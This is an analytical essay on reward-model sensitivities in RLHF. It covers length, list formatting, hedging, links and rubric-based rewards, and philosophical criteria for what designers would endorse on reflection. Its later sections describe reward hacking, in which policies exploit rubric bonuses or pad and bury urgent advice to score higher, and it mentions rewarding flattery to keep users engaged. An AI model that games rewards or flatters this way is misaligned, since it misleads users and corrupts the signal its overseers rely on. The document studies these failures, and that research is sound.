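# Criteria for deciding which reward-model sensitivities their designers would endorse

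## What it means for a reward model to be sensitive to a feature

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number representing how good the response is. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that steers an already fluent language model towards the answers people want. Nobody can write a formula that identifies a good answer to every question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Companies train the reward model on many of these choices so that it can score answers no person has seen.

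A reward model's scores can depend on features that nobody planned for, where a feature is any property of a response that one can describe, such as its length or tone. Longer answers often score higher than shorter ones, and on some prompts so do answers formatted as lists. Some of this sensitivity may be appropriate, since a longer answer may be more thorough. Finding that a feature affects the score therefore doesn't settle whether it should.

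### From choices to scores

Training starts with a pile of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses and picks one, and the dataset records the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r. Developers then take a language model and attach a small final layer that converts its internal representation of prompt and response into one number, r(x, y). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe, which rests on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exponentials of scores, this becomes

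P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any score difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). This penalty is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it keeps growing as the chosen response falls further behind.

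Adding 100 to every score changes nothing in the formula, so only differences between scores matter, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The formula also doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so anything that separates chosen from rejected responses will lower the penalty. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the training data of many strong open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information would fit those choices best by scoring the response with the list about 0.64 points higher, because σ(0.64) is 0.655. This is true whether the annotators liked the layout or the lists happened to have better content.

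### From scores to a policy

Developers use the scores to change a second language model, the policy. The simplest way is selection: the policy generates several responses to each prompt, the developers keep the ones that score highest, and they fine-tune the policy on those. The other way is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected score. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses, π, has moved from that of the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact optimal policy, which assigns each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). At β = 1, the 0.64-point lead for lists therefore multiplies the starting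 model's odds of giving a list rather than an otherwise equal answer in prose by 1.9. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 600. Real training runs need not reach this optimum, but they push the policy toward it.

The same formula explains why some sensitivities never show up in the trained model's responses. If the starting model practically never writes a certain kind of response, a large multiplier can still leave its probability tiny. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) attach this caveat to their own findings in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. One finding was that a leading open reward model often gave higher scores to answers on political topics when the words had three spaces between them.

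### Measuring a sensitivity

Comparing long responses with short ones in ordinary data does not isolate length, because the two groups differ in content as well. A cleaner comparison uses a counterfactual pair: two responses to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature. Wang and colleagues obtain theirs by having a language model make a minimal rewrite. The reward model's sensitivity to a feature A is then the average score difference,

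S(A) = average, over prompts and pairs, of r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A).

They call this quantity "bias strength", and use "bias" only when it is positive and a judge model (a language model that compares responses) prefers the version without the feature. "Bias" therefore implies a judgment against the reward model's preference, whereas "sensitivity" refers only to the number.

A reward model's measured sensitivity to a feature also depends on the prompts used, so the claim that a model rewards lists is incomplete unless it specifies the prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time topped the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, only bold text raised the score. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists also raised it strongly.

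Averages can mislead as well. Suppose that a feature adds 0.1 to the score in nine pairs and subtracts 2 in the tenth. The average change is −0.11, yet the version with the feature scores higher in nine of the ten pairs, so the skew rate used by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which counts these wins, would be 90%. *DynaCF* (2026) instead uses the absolute change, which would average 0.29 here, and also records whether the change reverses a preference. Absolute changes cannot cancel out, but they don't show the direction of the effect. The paper also classes formatting, verbosity and tone as surface properties at the outset, so using its measure, like using the word "bias", partly prejudges whether a sensitivity is acceptable.

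### Three questions that come apart

An experiment on the reward model can show whether a feature moves the score. Whether the feature tracks quality, meaning whatever the designers want the score to measure, depends on the responses themselves and not on the reward model. Whether the feature should move the score is a judgement informed by both of these findings.

Bharadwaj and colleagues show that answering the first question is a poor substitute for answering the third. They built counterfactual pairs for five features and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models and judge models they tested favoured the list version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. The preference for lists was stronger, but people liked lists too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate for any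 of the five features, while the mismatch on length was substantial. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on extra examples in which the response with the feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 3.4 points for length but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the original models had favoured lists about as often as people did and the training overcorrected them.

A majority vote among three crowdworkers shows what most of them preferred after a short reading. That preference can differ from quality, because people can be swayed by padding too.

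A reward model can also be sensitive to a feature without much effect on its accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that every model it analysed favoured the longer candidate on a test of utilitarian judgement, by 0.07 to 0.14 in log-odds per token. Ten extra tokens would raise the probability of choosing the longer text from 50% to between 67% and 80%. Yet the estimated accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of the raw accuracy.

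### Four recurring cases

Researchers have studied length more than any other feature. A longer answer can cover more of what the user needs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favor length because it correlates with comprehensiveness. But a policy can then raise its score by restating the question or repeating its conclusion, which makes the answer longer without covering anything more.

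The value of list formatting depends more obviously on the task. Numbered steps make a repair guide easier to follow, but a list tends to drop the connections between the points of an argument, which carry much of its content. A reward model that learned from how-to prompts that lists are good would be right about those prompts but wrong to apply the same preference to essays.

Expressions of uncertainty, or hedges, improve an answer when the answer really is uncertain. A doctor who says "probably" where the evidence is mixed gives better information than one who leaves it out. The same word makes an answer less useful when the fact is well established, and rewarding hedging in general encourages a policy to hedge everywhere. There is little direct evidence on whether reward models respond to hedges themselves. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes one reward model trained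 on pairs in which the preferred response was the more polite one and contained 37% more hedge words. After training, the rank correlation between the model's score margins and the difference in hedging was 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the base model. But the preferred responses were also 29% longer and often had exclamation marks, so the result does not show that the hedges themselves affected the score. It does show how a reward model could learn such a pattern from data that nobody assembled with hedging in mind.

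The last case is advice to see a mental health professional. Wang and colleagues found it through an automated search for sensitivities, using prompts in which users ask for confirmation of a conspiracy theory. On validation prompts, adding a sentence that suggests professional support if the topic is causing distress raised the reward model's score, while the judge model preferred the answer without it. In one prompt, the user is convinced that the rapper Tupac Shakur faked his death and lives in Cuba. The original response declines to help, and the rewritten one adds a recommendation to see a professional, which doesn't help answer the question and may well come across as condescending. For a user whose beliefs are frightening them and ruining their sleep, the same sentence could be the most valuable part of the reply. It is also conditional ("if this is causing you distress") and takes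 only a few seconds to read, so even someone who finds it misplaced in the Tupac case might tolerate it.

### What "spurious" means

Papers on reward models often settle such cases by calling the feature "spurious". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for instance, calls response length a "well-known spurious feature" in mathematical reasoning. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) surveyed 287 papers from across the field and found that only 12, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. The rest, when they justified the label at all, used one or more of four "frames", each a working idea of which correlations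 a model should use.

| Frame | Papers | A model should use only correlations that |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 (44%) | hold on unseen data |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | are relevant to the task |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | are not socially or ethically harmful |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | a person would use for the same task |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers use several frames. These papers usually don't mention that the frames can conflict, as they do over length.

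If relevance is the criterion, whether a reward model should be sensitive to length depends on the prompt. Length doesn't make a correct proof more correct, so the label in the mathematics paper has some justification, but length is much more relevant when the prompt asks for a thorough explanation. That paper plots its reward model's average score against length and counts a nearly flat line as success. A flat line would be the wrong result if the longer solutions in the sample were also more complete.

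Whether a correlation generalizes depends on which unseen data one has in mind. Length may predict quality well in fresh responses from the same source as the training data, then stop doing so once a policy has learned to pad. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which data a correlation must generalize to, and point out that no correlation survives every possible change. The human-likeness criterion permits some preference for length, because annotators have it too, and rules out only a preference stronger than theirs. Bell and Wang doubt, however, that a reward model should always copy human weaknesses. The harmfulness criterion usually permits a preference for length, since padding mostly just wastes time, though in an emergency a buried instruction could hurt someone.

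The statistical definition of "spurious" does not settle which correlations a reward model should use, because a spurious correlation can still help with prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights. The moon's phase drives both, so the correlation between them is spurious, yet brightness predicts the tide fairly well. Length and quality may be related in a similar way, since a writer's care makes an answer both longer and better, but adding words alone doesn't improve it. Length would then be spurious in the strict sense but still some evidence of quality, and someone would have to decide whether the score should use it.

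### Whose verdict counts

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness more often reflects what the developer or user intended and is rarely a property of the data. For a reward model, the intentions that matter first are those of its designers, the people responsible for what it is supposed to reward. In a company, these are the staff who write the annotation guidelines and decide how the finished assistant should behave. Annotators supply the labels but don't set the aim, and they may want different things from the designers. Someone who downloads an open reward model and trains a policy against it also becomes a designer, because they have chosen its scores as the target. The assistant's users are not designers, though any sensible designer will care about what serves them.

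A sensitivity is endorsed if the designers would accept it once they understood it and its effects, and unendorsed otherwise. Researchers have proposed or used four main criteria for deciding this: what designers would say on reflection, whether the sensitivity agrees with a written rubric, whether the score stays the same when the feature changes and quality does not, and whether the feature improves predictions of success on tasks with checkable answers. Applying any of these criteria also requires accounting for the size of the influence, how hard developers optimise against the score, the reliability of any language model used as a judge, and disagreement among designers or annotators.

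## What designers would endorse on reflection

Designers endorse a sensitivity on reflection if they would approve of it once they understood it. Most designers don't know about most of their model's sensitivities, so they have no opinion of them yet, and they may change their first opinion after looking at the evidence.

Researchers often measure something easier than endorsement on reflection, such as present approval, meaning what people say they prefer now. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses present approval as the standard in a search for reward-model biases. The method starts from 50 pairs of responses and keeps a possible bias only if the reward model and the human choose differently and an intervention on the responses confirms the suspected cause. This catches mistakes that people notice. But if annotators mistakenly prefer padded responses, as the reward model does, the two agree and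 the search drops the pair.

Another substitute is what the designers intended when they commissioned the training data. They probably had no intentions about many features, such as triple spaces or web links. Where they did have intentions, these may have rested on bad information, as Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

Revealed preferences, which observers infer from conduct, are hard to identify. A company that learns its assistant flatters users and releases it anyway may like the flattery, may not mind it, or may be trying to meet a deadline. Gabriel notes that many different goals fit any observed behaviour. Users' conduct is also ambiguous. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that someone may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values.

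Designers also need to know exactly what they are endorsing, which includes the feature, the context, the direction and size of the effect, and its known consequences. Suppose that putting repair instructions in a list raises the score by half a point, and that a policy trained on those scores uses lists in nearly every repair guide but still writes condolences in prose. A designer could accept this but object if the same half-point increase had led the policy to put condolences in lists too.

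Endorsement also depends on the alternatives. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to reduce their preference for lists, the models moved further from human judgement. A designer who dislikes a mild preference for lists might reasonably keep it if such training were the only remedy.

### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers developed the idea of endorsement on reflection to explain how people can endorse some of their desires and disown others. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt separates first-order desires (desires to do things) from second-order desires (desires about one's own desires). In his best-known example, an addict wants a drug but also wants that craving not to be what moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this second kind of want a second-order volition. An annotator who picks the longer answer while wishing that length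 didn't sway her is in a similar position on a small scale, and the training label records only her choice.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, so something else must give it authority over the rest. Frankfurt later replied that a person can end the regress of higher-order desires by committing to a desire wholeheartedly, without expecting that more thought would change her mind.

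In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard describes reflective endorsement as a test in which people step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. She finds a version of this test in Hume, who asked whether we still approve of our moral feelings once we understand where they come from. Korsgaard thinks approving of a disposition in general isn't enough. She imagines a lawyer who comes across a valid will that leaves a fortune to someone who will waste it. Respect for wills may be an excellent disposition, but the lawyer still needs a reason to act on it this time. Korsgaard's Kantian version therefore applies the test to each motive as the person acts on it. Designers face the same problem when they approve in general of a reward model's tendency to favour cited sources, then meet a prompt where citations get in the way of a good answer.

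John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), concerns judgements instead of desires. A person starts with considered judgements about particular cases, made calmly and without a personal stake, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit. Suppose a designer holds that formatting should never affect the score but also judges a numbered repair guide better than the same text in one block. She might keep the judgement and narrow the principle to formatting that makes an answer no easier to use. A later example could require changing the new principle too, since Rawls treats both principles and judgements as open to revision.

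Peter Railton's account of a person's good adds an imaginary adviser. In "Moral Realism" (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed and rational version of him, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On this account, a person's good depends on what the adviser wants for him in his actual situation, which can differ from what the adviser would want for himself.

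Michael Smith uses a similar structure in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to say what people have reason to do. His fully rational adviser has all the relevant true beliefs, no relevant false ones, and a coherent set of desires. In an example Smith adapts from Watson, a man has just lost a humiliating game of squash and wants to hit the winner with his racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but he would advise the actual man to leave, because the actual man would lose his temper if he got that close. For the same reason, ideally informed designers might recommend a crude length penalty for a reward model that can't distinguish padding from content, even though a perfect reward model wouldn't need one.

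Railton and Smith disagree about whether everyone's advisers would give the same advice. Railton ties each person's good to that person's own make-up, while Smith expects fully rational people to converge. Smith's view implies that well-informed designers at rival companies would eventually agree on which reward-model sensitivities to endorse. Gabriel doubts that we can rely on such convergence, because philosophers who think reason can determine our ends still disagree about what those ends are.

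### Which idealization, and why its verdict should count

David Sobel criticized full-information accounts in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). To compare the lives open to you, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some of those experiences can't coexist in one mind. For example, someone who has known great luxury may no longer be able to feel what a simple life is like for a person who has known nothing else. Giving the adviser the experiences one at a time, with amnesia in between, raises problems about how the adviser would remember and compare them. Sobel also worries that an adviser so much better off than you might view your life with something like pity or contempt, and so advise you poorly.

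Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) questions whether a fully informed version of a person has the authority to determine what is good for her. Taking in all that information would change her character and concerns, and how it changed them could depend on the order in which she learned things. The informed version may have an outlook that the original person doesn't recognise as hers, in which case it is unclear why she should care what that version wants for her.

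One reply is to idealize less. Rosati herself later proposed that idealization must use conditions whose results the person would care about in ordinary good circumstances, when she is calm, awake and thinking clearly. David Enoch raised a different objection in 2005, asking why anyone who thinks that value comes from our attitudes should want to correct those attitudes at all. Sobel answered that information shows people what the thing they desire is really like, so a desire that disappears when they learn the facts was a desire for something else.

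Designers need much less idealizing than Lonnie does, because they have to understand only one sensitivity and its effects, not compare every life they might lead. Sobel's problem of incompatible experiences therefore mostly doesn't arise. Rosati's objection still applies in a milder form. A designer who has read ten thousand chatbot answers may have come to like or loathe their style in a way she would not have recognised as hers a year earlier. The natural remedy is for designers to agree beforehand which facts they will see and in what order, how long they will reflect, and who will take part. The verdict then has some authority over them because they chose the procedure before they knew its result.

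Idealization also does not correct bad aims. Gabriel restates Hume's point that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means, yet still want anything, including harm to themselves or others.

### The argument for the criterion

The case for judging sensitivities by the designers' reflective endorsement has three premises:

1. The designers' aims determine what counts as an error in a reward model.
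2. The aims they have stated are incomplete.
3. Informed reflection completes those aims better than any text does.

If all three hold, a sensitivity is an error when the designers would reject it on informed reflection and acceptable when they would keep it.

The first premise is true in a limited sense. A reward model is an instrument, so whether it is wrong depends on what it is for. A penalty on bad language, for example, is a fault in a model for writing crime fiction but useful in one for a children's tutor. But "error" here means only a failure to do what the designers want. A company that wants users to spend as long as possible with its assistant might, on full reflection, endorse a reward for flattery. The reward model would then be working correctly, though one could still object to the flattery on behalf of the users. The premise therefore supports a criterion for malfunction,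 but a criterion for what a reward model ought to reward also requires the premise that the designers' aims are decent.

The evidence for the second premise is good. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for the outputs of a language model that had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and picks the checks that best match those grades. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

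Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, first failed any output that included an entity other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly through grading.

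Participants who agreed on the wording of a criterion could still mean different things by it. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that "Nike" should not appear at all if the tweet contained only "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which checked for the hashtag character and matched only the second person's grades. A written rubric is better understood as a record of the designers' aims at one date than as the aims themselves.

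The study was small, had no comparison group, and did not test whether the revised criteria were better than the originals. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not have stopped the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a later ethnographic study, suggests that drift can slow. It followed experts who helped write criteria for a chatbot. Their criteria became more descriptive during an initial review, but the experts made no major structural changes after using the chatbot themselves. Perhaps the early review had already brought out most of what they cared about.

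The third premise is the weakest. Unlike reflection, a text stays the same from day to day, and other people can inspect it. It is also unfair to compare reflection with a document that nobody may revise, because designers who reflect well usually end up with a better document. The premise is defensible if limited to the claim that reflection on actual outputs completes the designers' aims better than a text they wrote before seeing any. Even this depends on their reflection yielding stable answers, and people's judgements are often unstable.

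Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared both times without warning. Each researcher's two overall ratings of it agreed only moderately (intraclass correlation 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement). An individual's rating would have had to move about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale for the change to be confidently considered real. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero, so there is little evidence that standards drifted in a particular direction, despite the paper's title.

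The same researchers were more consistent about which qualities they valued. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much weight participants gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities, and found no significant change in any of the weights. This doesn't prove that the weights stayed fixed, but it suggests that a reward-model designer's account of which qualities matter, and by how much, may be a better guide to what she would endorse than her verdict on a single pair of responses, which is noisy.

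Designers may sometimes have no settled attitude toward a sensitivity. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators' answers lie on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", which people produce because someone asked. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators may have thought about each item for a few seconds. Designers can think for longer, but they too may have no view on an obscure feature until someone asks and they invent one. Before then, they neither endorse the sensitivity nor reject it.

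### Learning or rationalization

If verdicts change, we need to know whether they have improved. The change may be learning, where a new fact corrects a mistake, or rationalization, where someone finds reasons for a conclusion that suits them or that they believe they have already reached. An experiment by Wu (2026) shows that the ability to give a good reason does not distinguish the two.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu had 50 online annotators choose the better of two chatbot responses and then justify their choice. In four of each annotator's trials, the justification page showed the rejected response under a heading that said the annotator had selected it. Annotators missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One annotator chose an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, even though it wrongly described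 Lucifer as a planet.

Some of the undetected justifications matched the annotator's original choice, so people may retain more than they report. The setting made the swaps easy to miss, because the annotators no longer had the two responses side by side and had no stake in the text. A designer who examines a sensitivity for an afternoon is in a better position than those annotators. But she also has motives they lack, since she may have built the reward model and may know that retraining it would delay a release.

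A better sign of learning is that the new verdict depends on the new fact. If a designer drops her objection to long answers because users turned out to read them to the end, she should object again if she learns that the reading data were wrong. If she doesn't, the data weren't her reason for changing her mind. Another sign is that she applies the new standard even where it is inconvenient. The participants who relaxed their proper-noun rule may have discovered that the strict rule excluded useful answers, or they may have lowered their standard to match what the model could do. Showing them a better model's outputs would help distinguish the two, because people who had merely got used to mediocre output would probably want the strict rule back.

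If designers who see the trained policy first reach a different verdict from those who see it later, the verdict also depends partly on the order of the evidence. Wu recommends procedures that make people state their criteria before they choose. For designers, that could mean writing down in advance which findings would lead them to reject a sensitivity.

Designers' verdicts can also change because their aims change, without any learning or rationalization. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish people who learn more about what they want from people whose values change. A company that turns its general assistant into a tool for schools may start to reject sensitivities it used to endorse. Its new verdicts are no better informed than the old ones, since only its aim has changed, so reflective endorsement gives no way to rank them.

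### Norms for the role instead of anyone's preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. They would not use the designers' preferences as the standard, however well informed. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to the person who has to live with them, respects the values behind a request, and considers others the request might harm.

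They think current practice is closer to this than its vocabulary suggests. An annotator who compares two responses for helpfulness is usually judging how well each meets a standard, rather than reporting what she would like for herself. A dog show judge can likewise recognise a fine poodle without wanting one. On this reading, preferences are evidence about the standard and have no authority of their own.

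Under the proposal, a reward model's sensitivity to flattery is an error even when the company wants flattery and its designers would endorse the sensitivity, because a good assistant doesn't flatter people to keep them talking. By the same standard, a sensitivity that counts as a fault shouldn't become a good one just because the staff change their minds.

Role norms are also hard to apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this complaint about appeals to what people would reflectively endorse, but "be a good assistant" doesn't specify how many points a bulleted list should be worth either. Somebody has to decide particular cases, and the sensible way to do that is to reflect on them with the relevant facts to hand. Gabriel similarly favours aligning AI with fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. So the role-norm view retains reflection but changes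 the question designers reflect on from "do we want this?" to "does a good assistant do this?", and it gives users and others a say in the answer. Where designers sincerely aim to build a good assistant, the two questions will usually have the same answer.

### A worked case: the penalty on web links

Suppose a team learns that its reward model gives lower scores to responses that contain web links. The designers know only the feature and the direction of its effect, so each imagines the context. One pictures a medical answer with a link to a public health agency and calls the penalty a bug. Another remembers language models that made up plausible addresses and is glad of the penalty. A third works on product descriptions, where links are often unwelcome. Shankar and colleagues, for example, included "absence of links" among their evaluation criteria for a pipeline that wrote such descriptions.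 At this stage, designers who had no opinion may form a provisional one, and their disagreement can show the team that it needs to ask about context.

The team then looks at counterfactual pairs that differ only in the link. Suppose a working link to the right page and an invented link each lower the score by 1.2 points. This weakens the second designer's reason for accepting the penalty, because the reward model is not separating real links from fake ones. It reads only text and can't open a page. She may now endorse the penalty on invented links but reject it on working ones.

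She can't have both with this reward model, so she has to weigh them. Suppose she thinks an invented link does three times as much harm as a working link does good. If a fraction p of the policy's links are invented, the average value of a link is (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, which is negative when more than a quarter of them are invented. If the policy invents 40% of its links, she has a reason to accept some penalty on links. If it can search the web and invents only 2%, she has a reason to reject the penalty altogether. Her values are the same in both cases, so if she changed her verdict, it would be because she had learned which case she was in. She could not have learned that from the pairs, because it depends on what the policy writes.

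Finally, the team examines a policy trained against the reward model. A seemingly modest penalty of 1.2 points can have a large effect when β is small. At β = 1, the optimal policy would have about 30% of the starting model's odds of including a link, other things being equal. At β = 0.1, the odds would fall by a factor of more than 160,000. The team might find that the policy never gives a link, even to a user who asks for the address of a benefits application form, and instead advises people to "visit the official website". Designers who had accepted the penalty as a guard against fake links could well reject it after seeing this. But if the starting model almost never gave links, training may have changed very little that users would notice, which would weaken the objection to the penalty. The results can also lead designers to consider alternatives, such as removing the penalty and using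 a separate program to check that each link works.

This last step is also the most open to rationalization. After a week of reading tidy answers without links, designers may decide that links were always clutter, particularly if retraining is expensive. They could test this judgment by asking colleagues who haven't seen the trained policy to judge the same answers with working links restored.

Someone on the team might instead want to keep the penalty because links take users out of the app and the company earns more when they stay. The team could fully understand the sensitivity and still endorse the penalty for this reason after any amount of reflection, even though a good assistant would give the user the address of the form.

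## Written rubrics and the features they leave out

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that people or models use to grade responses. It is more consistent than reflection and can be inspected, so designers can judge a reward model's sensitivities by whether they match the rubric. But every rubric leaves out most features of a response, so designers need to decide what an omission means. Suppose the team had written a rubric for questions about benefits that included the criterion "explains how to apply". The rubric doesn't mention web addresses, and it isn't obvious whether an answer without one meets the criterion.

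### Agreement with a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a common way to turn a rubric into a reward. Criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something a response should have and negative for something it should avoid. A judge model reads the response and records g_k = 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

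R = [ Σ w_k g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |w_k|.

R runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a parent asks about a six-week-old baby with a fever, and the rubric has four criteria: tells the parent to get medical care now (weight 5), names warning signs (2), uses plain language (1) and suggests aspirin (−2). A short, plain answer that sends the parent to hospital and mentions neither warning signs nor aspirin scores (5 + 1 + 2) / 10 = 0.8, where the last 2 points are for not suggesting aspirin. Naming the warning signs would raise the score to 1.

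To test a sensitivity to a feature A, designers can take counterfactual pairs, measure the average change in the reward model's score, S(A), and compare it with the average change in the rubric score:

D(A) = average of R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A).

The sensitivity agrees with the rubric if S(A) and D(A) have the same sign, and conflicts with it if they have opposite signs. If D(A) is zero and S(A) is not, the rubric gives no reason to favor or penalize the feature on those prompts, so the test is inconclusive. A feature can change the rubric score even if the rubric doesn't mention it. For example, adding a hospital's phone number might lead the judge model to conclude that the answer tells the parent to get care now.

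Some developers train the policy directly on the rubric score R, without a separate reward model. The rubric and its judge model then serve together as the reward model. Comparing the score with the rubric can reveal only the judge model's mistakes, so checking whether the rubric itself omits something important requires another standard.

### Two readings of silence

On the closed reading, only features that the rubric lists may move the score. The best argument for this reading is that a rubric is useful only if it rules things out. If a reward model may also respond to unlisted features that somebody thinks are good, the designers can defend any sensitivity by calling it part of a good answer, and an outside auditor has no written standard to check the score against. The closed reading also gives designers a reason to write down what they care about before a policy starts to exploit what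 they left vague. Courts sometimes read statutes in a similar way, under the maxim that naming some things excludes others.

On the open reading, a rubric samples a wider standard, much as an exam samples a syllabus. The best argument for this reading is that nobody can list every criterion. Shankar and colleagues found that practitioners keep discovering criteria as they grade. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that an author can list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it could mislead, ramble or be subtly false. The fever rubric has no criterion about doses, so an answer that met the first three criteria and didn't suggest aspirin would score a perfect 1 even if it recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol. On the closed reading, a reward model would be wrong to mark this answer down.

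The comparison with exams also shows the problem with relying on the open reading. Ten questions fairly sample a syllabus only if the students don't know them in advance, and a policy that trains on a rubric for thousands of steps is like a student who has already seen the questions.

### Four kinds of unlisted feature

Asking how each unlisted feature relates to the rubric's criteria and its authors' goals is more useful than treating all unlisted features alike, as both readings do.

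A listed criterion implies some features that it doesn't name. One medical criterion in the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used requires "clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand". It doesn't mention definitions, but an answer that leaves "hemodilution" unexplained fails the criterion as its author presumably meant it. The address of the benefits form is a similar case if a user can't apply without it. The test is whether a response could serve the criterion's purpose without the feature or a substitute for it.

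Rubric writers may also not think to include ordinary good practice, because it applies to every answer in the field. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases to recommend a high-risk test that the patient didn't need. The rubric reward rose by 0.3 points, less than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase. No criterion forbade needless tests, so the answers lost no points for them. A reward model that penalised needless tests would go beyond the text of the rubric, but few doctors would object.

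Many of the features that rubrics leave out are irrelevant. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for phrases of blessing to a rubric reward for health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus and scored 43.2 on HealthBench, which grades responses in medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians. The same training without the bonus produced a score of 47.4. The phrases are harmless in themselves, but rewarding them may have made the training improve medical content less.

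Finally, an unlisted feature can work against the rubric's purpose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a trained policy's answer in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. This answer would meet a criterion that only requires it to recommend calling 911. Whoever wrote the criterion presumably wanted the user to make the call, and a long preamble makes that less likely. Rewarding the preamble would be a mistake even though the rubric doesn't mention it.

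Which kind a feature belongs to also depends on the prompt. For example, "easy to follow" implies numbered steps in a repair guide but not in a letter of condolence. People will disagree about how to sort features, especially about which ones count as ordinary good practice, because designers can easily mistake their own tastes for the standards of a field.

### What happens when only the list counts

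Developers who train a policy on a rubric reward are in effect testing the closed reading, since nothing outside the criteria is supposed to count. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and a judge model, which they call the verifier, graded the responses. Such training can fail because the verifier credits a response for criteria it doesn't meet. It can also fail when the verifier grades correctly, because a response can meet the criteria and still be a worse answer.

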